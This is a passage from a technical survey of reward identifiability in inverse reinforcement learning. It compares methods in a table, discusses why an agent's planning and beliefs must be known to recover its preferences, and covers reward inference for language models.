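| Route | What the learner needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Any environment on request (Amin and Singh) | control over all transitions, a flawless expert, rewards on states | scale and a constant |
| Corrections from task to task (Amin and colleagues) | a person who notices costly mistakes, known task rewards | whatever no task has tested |
| One random expert (Cao and colleagues) | known transitions, discount and temperature | one number per state |
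| Several random experts (Rolland and colleagues) | the same, plus a shared reward and sufficiently different environments or discounts | a constant, and more if the state includes exogenous variables |
| Several imperfect experts (Kim and colleagues) | a valid limit on each one's shortfall | a set that still includes constants |
| Few changes or few patterns (Shehab and colleagues) | a true assumption about structure, very accurate policies | errors the assumption hides |

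All of these routes depend on a correct account of how the expert turns rewards into choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to recover an agent's preferences if the learner doesn't know how the agent plans. In the corridor, an expert who always goes right could be choosing the best action under (0, 0, 1) or the worst action under (0, 0, −1). Both rewards have the same l1 norm. The two experts would also behave identically in every environment, so none of the experiments above could tell them apart. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known and training a model to predict rewards from behaviour. This needs no theory of how people choose, but it works only if they choose the same way when the reward is unknown.

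The problem is especially clear for language models. When a model answers a single prompt, there is no next state, so the formula of Cao and colleagues reduces to τ times the log-probability of the answer, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. This fully determines the model's preferences among answers to a given prompt, but only under the assumption that the model values an answer more if it gives that answer more often. If the model also gives some answers out of error or habit, the formula treats those as preferences.

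Recent work on language models mostly looks for richer evidence. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats a model's outputs as demonstrations and infers a probability distribution over objectives instead of a single one. It reports that ambiguity shrinks as evidence is added in rounds, and it checks whether the inferred objective relies on shortcuts. *Learning from Failures* (2025) learns rewards from pairs of better and worse responses. It gives special weight to pairs that a reward model ranks incorrectly, because pairs that many rewards already rank correctly do little to distinguish those rewards.

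We may be as uncertain about an agent's beliefs as about its reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions an agent might still take after its environment changes, when its beliefs about the world are unknown. A corridor expert who has never seen the way to state 3 blocked may not realise that it now is, and would then keep pressing "right" in state 2 even if it prefers state 1 to state 2. A learner that assumes the expert knows the new transitions would infer that the expert likes state 2.
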